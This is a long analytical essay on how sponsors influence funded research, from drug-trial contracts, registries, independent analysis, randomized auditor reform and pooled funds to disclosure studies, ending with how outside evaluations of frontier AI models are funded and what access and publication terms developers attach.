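Any time limit should run from a date the sponsor does not control. The *Accelerated Clinical Trial Agreement* (ACTA, 2014), a standard form for US companies and research institutions, sets an 18-month period for publication that starts when the study is complete. According to WCG's *ACTA Template Updates* (2026), completion under the November 2025 revision includes the final database lock, after which nobody should change the data. A sponsor that runs the database could therefore delay the start of the 18 months by postponing the lock. Adding a fixed calendar date as a backstop would prevent this.

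The definition of confidential information needs as much care as the review period. Dong's contract included the study's own data in that definition, so an ordinary secrecy clause let the sponsor block publication. An agreement between Coca-Cola and the University of South Carolina's research foundation let the company remove confidential information from drafts, and its definition included the study protocol. A paper has to describe its protocol, so the company could in principle have cut parts of the methods section. A narrow definition lists the secrets in advance and excludes the results and anything a reader needs to judge them. The same distinction matters for redaction rights in AI evaluations.

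### Holding the data

The right to publish is of little use without the data. When UCSF researchers refused to put Immune Response's own statistical analyses into their paper on Remune, the company's experimental AIDS vaccine, the company withheld some of the data and demanded that they not publish. They published anyway, and in September 2000 the company began a $7 million legal action. It ended only after the university filed a counterclaim, arguing that the contract had a clause permitting publication, which Dong's contract lacked.

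The sponsor owned all the data in 20 of the 42 Danish trials from 2012 and 2013, and the researchers owned the data in six. Paludan-Müller and colleagues could not tell who owned the data in the other 16. Ownership matters less, however, than whether the researchers have a complete copy of the data and an explicit right to use it. If they have both, the sponsor can own the data without controlling the paper.

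In a trial at many hospitals, each team may hold only its own patients' records. Schulman's survey of 108 medical schools covered agreements signed in late 2001 and early 2002. Duke Health reported that, at the median school, 1% of agreements for multi-hospital trials guaranteed the authors independent access to all the data. The figure was 50% for institutions that coordinated a trial. "Reasonable access" in a contract could mean access to one hospital's records, or to tables that the company has prepared.

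A sponsor that cannot block a paper can still try to publish its own analysis first, as the company did with its reanalysis of Dong's data. An agreement can require the sponsor to wait for the researchers' paper, but only until a set deadline, so that slow or reluctant researchers cannot keep a result unpublished indefinitely.

### Coca-Cola's right to end a study

Coca-Cola has made unusually explicit promises about the research it funds. It stated on its website that researchers had full control of the design, conduct, analysis and interpretation of their studies, that it encouraged them to publish, and that it expected them to disclose its funding. It also denied that it could prevent publication or that its funding depended on the results. In *Always read the small print*, Steele, Ruskin and colleagues compared these promises with five agreements from four universities in the United States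 and Canada.

Coca-Cola did not control the studies day to day, and none of the agreements made funding conditional on results. Several let the company read and comment on drafts, but the researchers could reject its comments unless confidential information was involved. The South Carolina agreement let the company delay a paper by up to 120 days to protect its commercial interests or file a patent. These terms mostly matched what the company had promised.

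The termination clauses fit less well. Coca-Cola could end the South Carolina agreement on 15 days' notice without giving a reason. A 2012 agreement with Louisiana State University's Pennington Biomedical Research Center covered a study of what people drink while exercising in the heat. If that agreement ended early, the centre had to stop work, return all copies of the sponsor's data and hand over its unfinished work. Both sides also had to approve in writing any publication before the final report, although the same article of the agreement stated that Coca-Cola would not be approving the content. If the company had ended the study early, the researchers might have been left without the material they needed to publish, even if they had the right to do so.

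Steele and colleagues found no sign in the emails that Coca-Cola had used these powers to suppress a result. The company did drop one South Carolina programme after several months without contacting the researchers, but nothing linked this to unwelcome findings. Coca-Cola told the BMJ that it had no right to prevent publication (Mahase, 2019, *Coca-Cola contracts could allow it to “quash” unfavourable research findings*). Five contracts are a small sample, and Ruskin co-directs the campaign group that obtained them. All five are older than the formal principles Coca-Cola issued in 2016, but the company had claimed that its funding since 2010 met the same standards.

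A sponsor's right to terminate can influence a study even if the sponsor never uses it. Suppose a team has a four-year study worth $300,000 a year, and after two years it must write a progress report when the early results look bad for the product. If the team thinks a frank report would raise the chance of termination by ten percentage points, the report has an expected cost of $60,000, a tenth of the remaining $600,000. If the sponsor can also recall the data, a frank report raises the chance of losing two years' work by the same amount. The team can avoid both risks by writing a vague report, or by choosing outcomes cautiously at the start. This can happen without the sponsor making a threat or knowing what the team is thinking, so there would be no evidence of it in the sponsor's emails.

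The wording in the table reduces what the team can lose. Companies may resist the limit on reasons for ending a study, since few will want to commit years of funding to a product they might abandon. If a sponsor insists on being able to leave at any time, the researchers can still ask to keep the data, publish what they have and recover costs they cannot cancel. Those terms let the company save money by ending a study without letting it hide the result.

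### Disclosure, payment and disputes

One of the Coca-Cola agreements allowed the researchers to name the company as funder "if Sponsor so requests, and only if Sponsor requests". Journals require disclosure, so this probably had little effect on papers, but a report or press release could have left the funder out. Naming the funder is also not enough. One paper from the South Carolina research credited an "unrestricted" grant, but the university official responsible for its research contracts wrote in an email that the studies were not unrestricted. Readers can check such a description if the agreement itself is open to disclosure. Steele and colleagues want journals to publish funding agreements alongside papers, and companies to list the studies they have terminated.

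Payment terms can give a sponsor a weaker form of the same power. A sponsor that owes the last instalment only after accepting the final report can withhold the money while it disputes the wording. Fixed payment dates remove that leverage. The latest revision of the ACTA has the sponsor pay for "the conduct of" the study and drops earlier language about prorated and non-cancellable payments, so an institution that wants those protections may have to write them into the budget. No payment clause can stop a researcher's hope of another grant from influencing the work, which is one argument for pooled funds.

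If a dispute clause only requires the parties to negotiate in good faith, delay helps whichever party benefits from the status quo. Synthroid sales, for example, continued while the parties argued over Dong's paper. UCSF could have asked a court to rule on whether the clause was enforceable, but it never did, partly because the researchers feared a long case and doubted that the university would support them. An agreement should therefore allow publication to go ahead during any dispute that is not about a listed secret. The university also needs to promise, in the agreement or in its own policy, to defend researchers who publish within the agreement's terms.

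The sponsor may also change hands, as happened twice in the Dong case. Since November 2025, the ACTA has given an institution 30 days to investigate a company that is about to take over the agreement, and the right to withdraw without penalty. Withdrawal would not have helped Dong, whose study had ended years before BASF took over, so the agreement should also bind any new owner to the publication terms. The revised form does not specify which state's law applies, so in a dispute across state lines the two sides might have to argue about that first.

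### Rewriting the role-of-funder statement

An agreement on these terms gives authors something specific to report. Steele and colleagues stated in their own paper that their funder had no input into the design, conduct, analysis or writing. They went a little beyond this stock sentence by adding that the funder had neither received the manuscript nor commented on it.

A fuller statement can list, stage by stage, what the sponsor did and did not do. Suppose the draft report of a company-funded drug trial includes the sentence, "The funder had no role in study design, data collection, analysis or writing." The following statement could replace it, provided that each line is true.

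| Stage | Statement |
|---|---|
| Choice of question | "The company proposed a comparison of its drug with a placebo. The authors added a third group, who received the leading rival drug." |
| Choice of researchers | "The company approached the authors after reading their earlier trial. It had funded two of them before, in 2021 and 2023." |
| Design | "The authors wrote the protocol. The company commented once, and the authors accepted its suggestion of a higher maximum dose." |
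| Access to materials and data | "The company supplied its own drug free of charge. The authors hold all the data, and the company received a copy after they had finished the analysis." |
| Analysis | "University statisticians analysed the data according to the registered plan. The company did not pay them separately or see interim results." |
| Writing | "The authors wrote every draft, without a medical writer." |
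| Publication | "The company had 30 days to review the manuscript and no right to block it. It requested two changes. The authors corrected a manufacturing detail and declined to soften the conclusion. The funding agreement is in the appendix." |

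## Choosing safeguards beyond the agreement

A funding agreement binds only the parties who sign it, and the researchers usually have to enforce it against a company that may fund them again. Other safeguards bring in an outsider, such as a registry, a journal, or a fund that stands between the company and the researchers. None of them covers every stage of a study, so the choice depends on the stage at which the sponsor could do the most damage.

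### Preregistration and trial registries

Preregistration protects the analysis and the decision to publish. A registry entry records a trial's methods and main outcome before anyone knows the results, so readers can see if the trial was never published or if the paper reports a different outcome. Registration does not improve the design, though, so a trial with a badly chosen comparison drug remains unfair.

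The US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), keeps its own trial registry, and comparing it with the journals shows how much can go missing from them. Companies must register every trial they intend to use to support a drug's approval, with the methods fixed in advance. They later submit the raw data, which the agency's statisticians use to check the results. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and searched for the matching journal articles.

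The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were not published, 11 were published in papers that conveyed a positive result, and only three were published in papers that matched the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read every published trial would have found that 94% appeared positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive.

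In all 11 of the recast trials, the drug had not clearly beaten the placebo on the outcome that the protocol specified. Nine of the papers omitted that outcome, and two gave it less prominence than a more favorable one. The average benefit was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published effect was about a third too large. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. The difference matters when drafting an agreement, because a right to publish does not help if journals reject negative results.

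From 2005, leading medical journals required trials to be registered before they would publish them, and a 2007 US law required companies to register trials and post the results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Of the 30 trials, 15 were positive, and all 15 were published as positive. The table shows what happened to the other 15.

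| Trials the FDA did not judge positive | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Published as not positive | 3 | 7 |
| Published as positive | 11 | 2 |
| Not published | 22 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 15 |

The share of these trials published honestly rose from 8% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones. The follow-up counts 4 of 37 for the older drugs, which makes little difference. The 47% is uncertain because it comes from only 15 trials (95% confidence interval about 21% to 73%). The overstatement of the drugs' effect fell by half, to 0.05 standard deviations, and disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

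The follow-up's list of 30 trials allows a rough check on whether registration improved reporting. All 22 trials with a number in a public registry were published in some form, but six of the eight without one were not. This fits the idea that registration makes it hard to leave a trial unpublished. But five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, and they may have started before registration was routine. Turner and colleagues also point out that lawsuits and bad publicity might have improved reporting without any new rules.

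The two newer trials that were published as positive, both of desvenlafaxine, had registry numbers. Neither had found a significant benefit. A single paper pooled their data and used a method other than the main one to account for patients who dropped out, and together these produced a significant result. Each trial's own results were missing from the abstract and began on the fifth page of the results section. A registry entry lets a reader catch this, but only if the reader compares it with the paper.

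Registries also fail when nobody enforces them. By the time of the follow-up, the US government had left uncollected more than $5 billion in potential fines under the 2007 law, and many journals were still publishing trials that researchers had registered late or not at all. In a stricter form of preregistration, called a Registered Report, the journal reviews the plan and provisionally decides whether to publish the study before it begins. This is the only form of preregistration that also addresses editors' preference for positive results. More than 300 journals offered it by late 2021, but few of the major medical ones did.

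### Independent analysis

A sponsor's statisticians can influence a result through many small decisions, such as which patients to exclude. Independent analysis protects against this by having someone who does not work for the company analyze the raw data. It also protects access to the data, since the independent statistician needs the data to do the analysis.

The main test of this safeguard began in July 2005, when *JAMA* stopped publishing industry-funded trials unless a statistician at an academic institution had analysed the raw data. The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology's *Statement on JAMA Guidelines for Authors* (2005) records that the journal's author instructions already required at least one author with no ties to a commercial funder to vouch for having had "full access to all the data in the study". Catherine DeAngelis, then the journal's editor, told American Medical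 News (2010) that an editor with doubts about an analysis could call the dean of the statistician's institution; a journal has no comparable person to call at a drug company.

*JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies* (Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2010) counted the randomised trials published in the three years before and after the rule, both in *JAMA* and in two rival journals that had not changed their requirements. It counted a trial as industry-funded if a company had paid for any of it or supplied free materials.

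| Journal | Industry trials before | Industry trials after | Other trials before | Other trials after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* | 107 | 63 | 71 | 70 |
| *The New England Journal of Medicine* | 155 | 196 | 103 | 80 |
| *The Lancet* | 106 | 129 | 93 | 81 |

*JAMA* lost 44 industry trials and almost no others. The three journals together published slightly more industry trials after the rule than before, 388 compared with 368. The simplest explanation is that companies took their trials to journals with looser requirements, and there had been rumours of a boycott.

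The details fit this explanation less well. At *JAMA*, trials funded by industry alone fell from 49 to 39, while trials with both industry and non-commercial money fell from 23 to 5. Trials for which a company supplied only drugs or equipment fell from 35 to 19. Academic statisticians generally analyse these last two kinds of trial anyway, so the rule should hardly have affected them. Perhaps the editors became warier of industry trials in general, or authors misread the rule. Wager and colleagues asked *JAMA* for its acceptance rates by funding source, but the journal told them it had none available.

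The study did not measure whether the trials *JAMA* published were any more accurate, or find out whether the academic statisticians had changed anything.

Some statisticians disliked the rule from the start. Times Higher Education's *Journals reject tougher checks on data* reported that Stephen Evans and Kenneth Rothman called it "manifestly unfair" because it punished the innocent along with the guilty. It also reported that the international committee of journal editors had declined to adopt the rule. A letter to the BMJ, *More on JAMA's policy on industry sponsored studies*, asked which of the industry's known scandals an academic statistician would have prevented. It added that academics have their own biases and that regulators usually scrutinise their work less closely than a company's.

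The complaint about fairness is weak, because any audit inconveniences honest people. The question about scandals is harder to answer. An independent statistician would have had no chance to object when 22 antidepressant trials went unpublished, and could not have corrected a rival drug's dose after the trial was over. The 11 recast trials are a better case for the rule, since someone outside the company might have insisted on reporting the outcome specified in the protocol.

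*JAMA* ended the policy in June 2013. DeAngelis's successor, Howard Bauchner, argued that journals could now judge a trial's validity in other ways, because reporting had improved, protocols and analysis plans were more widely available, and researchers were gradually sharing more data (quoted in Policy & Medicine's *JAMA Drops Requirement for Independent Statistical Analysis for Industry Funded Trials*, 2013). This partly reversed his position in an earlier editorial on restoring confidence in the drug industry, summarised on The BMJ's blog, in which he had wanted academics who did not work for the sponsor to do the analysis. American Medical News' *JAMA changes editorial policy on trial-data analysis* (2013) noted that no other major medical journal had adopted the rule in its eight years.

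Bauchner was right that reporting had improved, as the newer antidepressant trials show. But a reviewer can learn from a published plan only what the company's statisticians meant to do, and needs the data to check whether they did it properly. The rule's main weakness was that it applied at only one journal, so a company could avoid it by submitting elsewhere. If a university or funder required independent analysis in every contract, the requirement would be harder to avoid, because a company can't easily move a study after signing.

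### Changing who picks and pays

Researchers who hope for another contract have a reason to please the company even if it never interferes. The most direct remedy is to stop the company from choosing and paying them. This protects the selection of researchers, and therefore their later judgements, from the company's influence.

The best evidence that this works comes from factory audits rather than research. The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures pollutants in the plant's air and water. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules barred auditors from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off anyone who filed false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of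 a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around two cities and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years. The rules had four parts:

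1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not when.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

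Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and other airborne particles, but the checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would look compliant without being suspiciously low.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since readings just below the limit were still much more common in the auditors' reports than in the repeat checks.

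Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the scheme. This difference also suggests that much of the false reporting was deliberate, because a firm that can report accurately at one plant presumably knows when its reports at another are false. The unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues describe in financial auditors may also have played some part.

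Plants under the new rules responded by polluting less, and six months after the last audits their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. Nearly all of the clear improvement was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of it. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The estimate depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine, since the same plants had long records of violations. Honest reports mattered to plants because the regulator could act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the electricity or water of about one plant in ten.

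Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An assigned auditor whom nobody checks could still take a bribe. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work despite the checks. An assigned auditor who was paid too little could not afford to take the measurements.

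Some separate evidence supports two of the parts, accuracy pay and surprise checks. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which looks like a response to the pay. Auditors also seem to have reported more accurately at plants under the old system after one of their clients in that system had received a surprise check. Neither comparison was part of the random assignment, so other changes could explain these results. A company that adopted only the central fund would have no grounds for expecting an 80% fall in biased reports.

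The results carry over to research only in part. The law required the plants to be audited and specified what auditors should measure, so the experiment could not test influence over the question or the design. No law requires a food company to pay for a study of its products, and a company that can't pick the researchers might not fund one. Repeat checks are also harder in research. Another team can measure the same chimney ten days later for a modest fee, but it can't rerun a four-year drug trial. A contract could instead provide for another team to rerun the statistical analysis or retest a sample of stored blood.

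### Pooled funds

A pooled fund makes the same change for research. Several companies, sometimes with a government, pay into a fund that selects the projects and researchers. This protects more stages of a study than any other safeguard here, because the fund can also choose the question and review the finished work.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has done this for air pollution since 1980. Its founding programme has traditionally received half its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and half from vehicle and engine makers. According to its *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025), no member of its board or science committees may be affiliated with a sponsor. Sponsors can suggest research priorities, but a research committee makes the final choice and recommends which applicants to fund. When a project ends, a separate review committee evaluates the report and writes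 a commentary to be published with it. HEI promises to publish all results, including those that disappoint its sponsors, and does not recommend policies.

HEI faced its hardest test in 1997, when the EPA relied on two studies to set a new limit on fine particles. The Six Cities study, by researchers at Harvard and elsewhere, had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found death rates 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A larger study using American Cancer Society data on about 552,000 adults had found a 17% difference. Industry and members of Congress demanded the studies' data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so Harvard and the society asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis.

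The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how the institute kept both sides at a distance. A panel of nine experts, none of whom had worked on the studies, invited teams to apply, and 13 did. The panel checked the strongest candidates for close ties to the original researchers, for work on the EPA's own review of the science, and for research meant to support one side in the argument over the limit. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Two members of the panel had published criticisms of this kind of research, and an advisory board included people from Mobil, the car workers' union and the EPA. The original researchers handed over their data and answered questions, but took no part in the reanalysis.

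Krewski's team first audited a sample of the records and repeated the original calculations. It obtained a risk ratio of 1.28 for the Six Cities study, compared with the original 1.26, and 1.18 for the larger study, compared with 1.17. It then tested whether other analyses would make the link disappear. None did, but some weakened it. In the Six Cities data, the link weakened substantially when the team allowed for the fall in particle levels over the years, though it remained statistically significant. In the larger study, it weakened when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, and for the resemblance between neighbouring cities.

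The carmakers stood to gain if the link was disproved, and the EPA if it was confirmed. In Oostrom's comparison of drug trials, the sponsorship effect was largest when rival companies had paid for all the trials, so opposed interests don't cancel out when each side funds its own studies. At HEI, both sides paid for the same study and agreed on the procedure before anyone knew the answer, which made the result difficult for either to dismiss. But this is only one case, and no experiment has compared pooled funding with direct funding the way Duflo and colleagues compared audits.

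The Health Effects Institute's (HEI's) own records show some of the weak points of pooled funds. Sponsors approve the members of its board, although those members must be independent. Sponsors also renew their support every five years, so HEI has a reason to please them, like a researcher hoping for another contract. HEI's affiliation rule does not cover everyone who comments on a report. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) names outside peer reviewers for its energy programme, including people from an ExxonMobil company and the American Petroleum Institute. Both organisations are listed among HEI's supporters. The review committee still makes the decision, but readers of the energy reports might want to know about these reviewers' affiliations.

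A fund that draws its credibility from equal contributions depends on both sides continuing to pay, and the balance between sponsors can also shift. In the year to June 2025, the EPA's grants for the air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. Some of the industry money may have been for energy research, so the exact split is unclear. The EPA's payments for energy research more than doubled that year.

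Pooled funds are also slow. Harvard wrote to HEI in April 1997, and the report came out in July 2000. That was acceptable for a pollution limit that the EPA would review years later, but such a delay would make a report useless for an AI model that its developer replaces every few months.

### When a foundation only passes the money on

An intermediary between a company and researchers does little good if the company has already helped decide what research it is paying for. The standard example is the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped in 2018. The trial was to assign about 7,800 people at raised risk of heart disease to have one alcoholic drink a day or none, and follow them for about six years. Five large drinks companies, including Anheuser-Busch InBev and Heineken, pledged roughly $68 million of the $100 million cost.

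The companies gave the money to the Foundation for the NIH rather than to the researchers. Congress had created the foundation, a charity, to raise private funds for the agency, and it was supposed to keep donors away from the science. In 2017 the lead investigator told the *New York Times* that the team had had no contact with the alcohol industry in planning the trial.

In March 2018 the same newspaper reported that scientists and officials from the NIH's alcohol institute had met industry representatives in 2013 and 2014, before the institute invited grant applications. According to the report, they had presented the trial as a chance to show that moderate drinking was healthy. The researcher who later won the grant had taken part. NIH rules forbid staff to solicit donations of this kind. In June 2018 a working group of NIH advisers concluded that the contacts appeared to have biased the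 scientific case for the trial towards finding a benefit, and that some staff had hidden the contacts from colleagues. The NIH ended the trial when only about 100 people had enrolled.

The advisers also criticised the design. The trial was large enough to detect a benefit to the heart but too small and too short to detect an increase in cancer, which develops slowly. The investigators could have truthfully reported that moderate drinkers had fewer heart attacks while having almost no reliable evidence about one of the main risks. They stood by the trial's integrity, and cost alone might have led honest researchers to a similar design. But donors who had heard the plans before they pledged could see what kind of result the trial was likely to produce.

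The drinks companies all wanted the same answer, whereas HEI's sponsors do not. HEI's sponsors also commit money to a five-year programme before a committee chooses the studies, while the drinks companies heard about a particular study and then decided to pay for it. To judge whether an intermediary offers real protection, a reader should therefore ask when the sponsor first discussed the study and with whom, which is much more informative than the name of the body that made the payment.

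### Disclosure

Disclosure informs readers about the sponsor and leaves them to judge how much to trust the result. It doesn't prevent influence at any stage, and it works only if readers notice it and adjust their judgment sensibly.

Doctors, at least, do notice who funded a trial. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, gave 269 American internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied each trial's rigor and whether the summary listed a drug company, the NIH or no funder. The doctors distinguished well between strong and weak trials, but they also rated the same trial as less rigorous when a company had funded it. Their odds of being willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one.

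The discount was similar for strong and weak trials, which worried some people. In an accompanying editorial, Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, argued that doctors should judge a trial by its design and data. That would be good advice if design and data always revealed a sponsor's influence. The Cochrane review found, however, that sponsored trials did as well as others on the standard quality checks and still produced more favourable results. Some discount for a rigorous sponsored trial is therefore reasonable. Halving the odds is about what the worked example earlier would justify if the entire gap came from sponsor influence, so the doctors' reaction was at the severe end of the plausible range. (Willingness to prescribe a drug is not quite the same as believing that it works.)

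If a funding statement gives only the company's name, readers will probably discount a study whose sponsor had no input as much as one whose sponsor ran the analysis. A company then gains little credibility by accepting strict terms. A statement of the sponsor's role at each stage of the study might help readers tell the two apart, but the experiment did not test one.

Disclosure can also affect the person who makes it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jars closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, others if it was high. The jars held about $18 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when their incentive was undisclosed and about $24 when it was disclosed.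 Guessers who knew of the incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they ended up worse off than those who didn't know.

The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the guessers to discount their advice and wanted to make up for it. They may also have felt that the guessers, once warned, could look after themselves. *The Burden of Disclosure*, a later set of experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing might seem like an accusation. The pressure eased if they heard about the conflict from someone other than the adviser or could decide in private.

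It is uncertain how far these results apply to published research. A journal's readers decide in private, so social pressure should matter less to them than to a patient facing a doctor. They can also inspect the methods, whereas the guessers could not inspect the advisers' reasoning. But declaring company funding might make a scientist feel freer to word a conclusion strongly, much as the advisers felt free to suggest $24, and readers could not tell from the declaration whether this had happened.

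Disclosure seems to work better when people can still avoid the conflict of interest. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers who could turn down a biasing arrangement did so more often if they would otherwise have had to disclose it. A researcher who knows that the contract will appear in the paper's appendix may ask for better terms or turn the money down. For this to happen, researchers must know about the requirement before they sign. A journal that asks about funding only when the manuscript arrives is too late to change the arrangement, though its readers still learn who paid and can check the statement against the protocol and the registry.

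## How outside evaluation of AI systems is paid for

Most published drug trials name their funder, but a system card may describe an outside group's test of an AI model without mentioning who paid for it. A reader then has to look up the group and its donors. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) did this for 75 public system cards, matching every evaluation cited in them to the organisation behind it and then to that organisation's funders.

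The mapping covers 519 evaluations. Developers ran 68% of them internally, which leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or roughly two per card. The same outside groups appear on several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. A small set of foundations, companies and governments provides much of the funding, which is more concentrated than it would be if funders and evaluators were paired at random.

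Random pairing is a weak baseline, because few funders are interested in dangerous AI capabilities and those few will tend to support the same groups. The counts also depend on which evaluations developers choose to mention in a card, and on what evaluators and funders choose to reveal about money. If they leave out as much as the social media researchers in the earlier study did, developers pay for more of this work than the mapping shows. The 68% is a share of evaluations, not of effort, so it could overstate or understate how much testing outsiders do.

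Developers give less attention to bias, privacy, labour and environmental impact. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside sources on these subjects, and found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial.

Few outside groups evaluate AI systems. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, put the whole field at a few dozen organisations worldwide. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio (which tests models' abilities in biology) and Irregular (which tests their hacking skills) as examples of specialised private evaluators. It also names two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

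### What developers supply

An evaluator of an unreleased model needs several things that only the developer has. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company has given outside assessors early versions of its models, selected internal results, versions that answer even harmful requests and, in several cases, the model's written reasoning. It also offers every assessor payment or free use of its models, though some decline, and never makes this compensation depend on the results.

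Whoever provides a resource may also be able to withdraw it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats a philanthropic grant as something the evaluator controls while it lasts, but free credits from a developer as giving only partial control. In the 12 African evaluation projects studied, teams that designed their own tests but relied on other people's computing or models were at most partly independent. Similarly, in an international exercise in 2025, Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran the models.

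Access also comes with conditions on publishing. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI released, assessors may use their work in research papers only after "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". The assessor's own work and anything an unreleased model produces are also classed as confidential. Betty Dong's contract for the thyroid drug study had both terms. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt does not limit it to those grounds. The company reviews and approves publications from outside assessments generally, so an evaluator cannot avoid the review by refusing a fee.

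Some newer terms are better. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company on specific questions. According to Apollo's summary of its own terms, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

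### Two policies on developers' money

METR and Apollo Research have made opposite choices about fees. METR describes its policy on its website, and Apollo summarises its own in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Fee from the developer | None | Generally a fair market rate, never dependent on the outcome |
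| Other money from developers | None, and no donations from employees of leading AI companies | No grants or investments outside the evaluation contract |
| Free use of models | Substantial | Not mentioned in the published rules |
| Staff with conflicts of interest | Limits conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports | Removes anyone with a financial interest in the developer from that evaluation |

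METR now refuses donations from employees of AI companies, but it was previously open to them under certain conditions. Its founder, Beth Barnes, explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of forum posts, that the individual donors could not be senior decision-makers and that such gifts had to make up less than half of METR's funding.

### The case for donations

A donor-funded evaluator can choose its own research questions, and a developer that dislikes a report can't cut the evaluator's budget. Donations have also been large enough to support a sizeable organisation. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

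The developer still controls access. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies". *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, which gave it no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. METR now publishes many of its assessments, but its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information, so the people who know most about a company may be the least free to talk about it.

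Evaluators depend less on developers if they need less access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, distinguishes between generating new facts about a model and analysing evidence that already exists. He wrote that losing official relationships with developers would set Redwood back but not threaten its existence. A group that mostly analyses published evidence can risk annoying a developer, although it can only analyse what the developer has published.

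Donations can also be erratic. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million and relied on its reserves. These figures probably exaggerate the drop, since charities often record a multi-year grant in the year they receive it. But an organisation with a few large donors has to plan for years like that. In *Funders*, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and builds tests for models, lists more than $34 million since March 2025 from a single grant-maker, Coefficient Giving.

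Donors have no product under test, but they can have opinions about AI risk. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) notes that several of METR's funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risks. If such donors influenced METR at all, they might do so by rewarding alarming findings.

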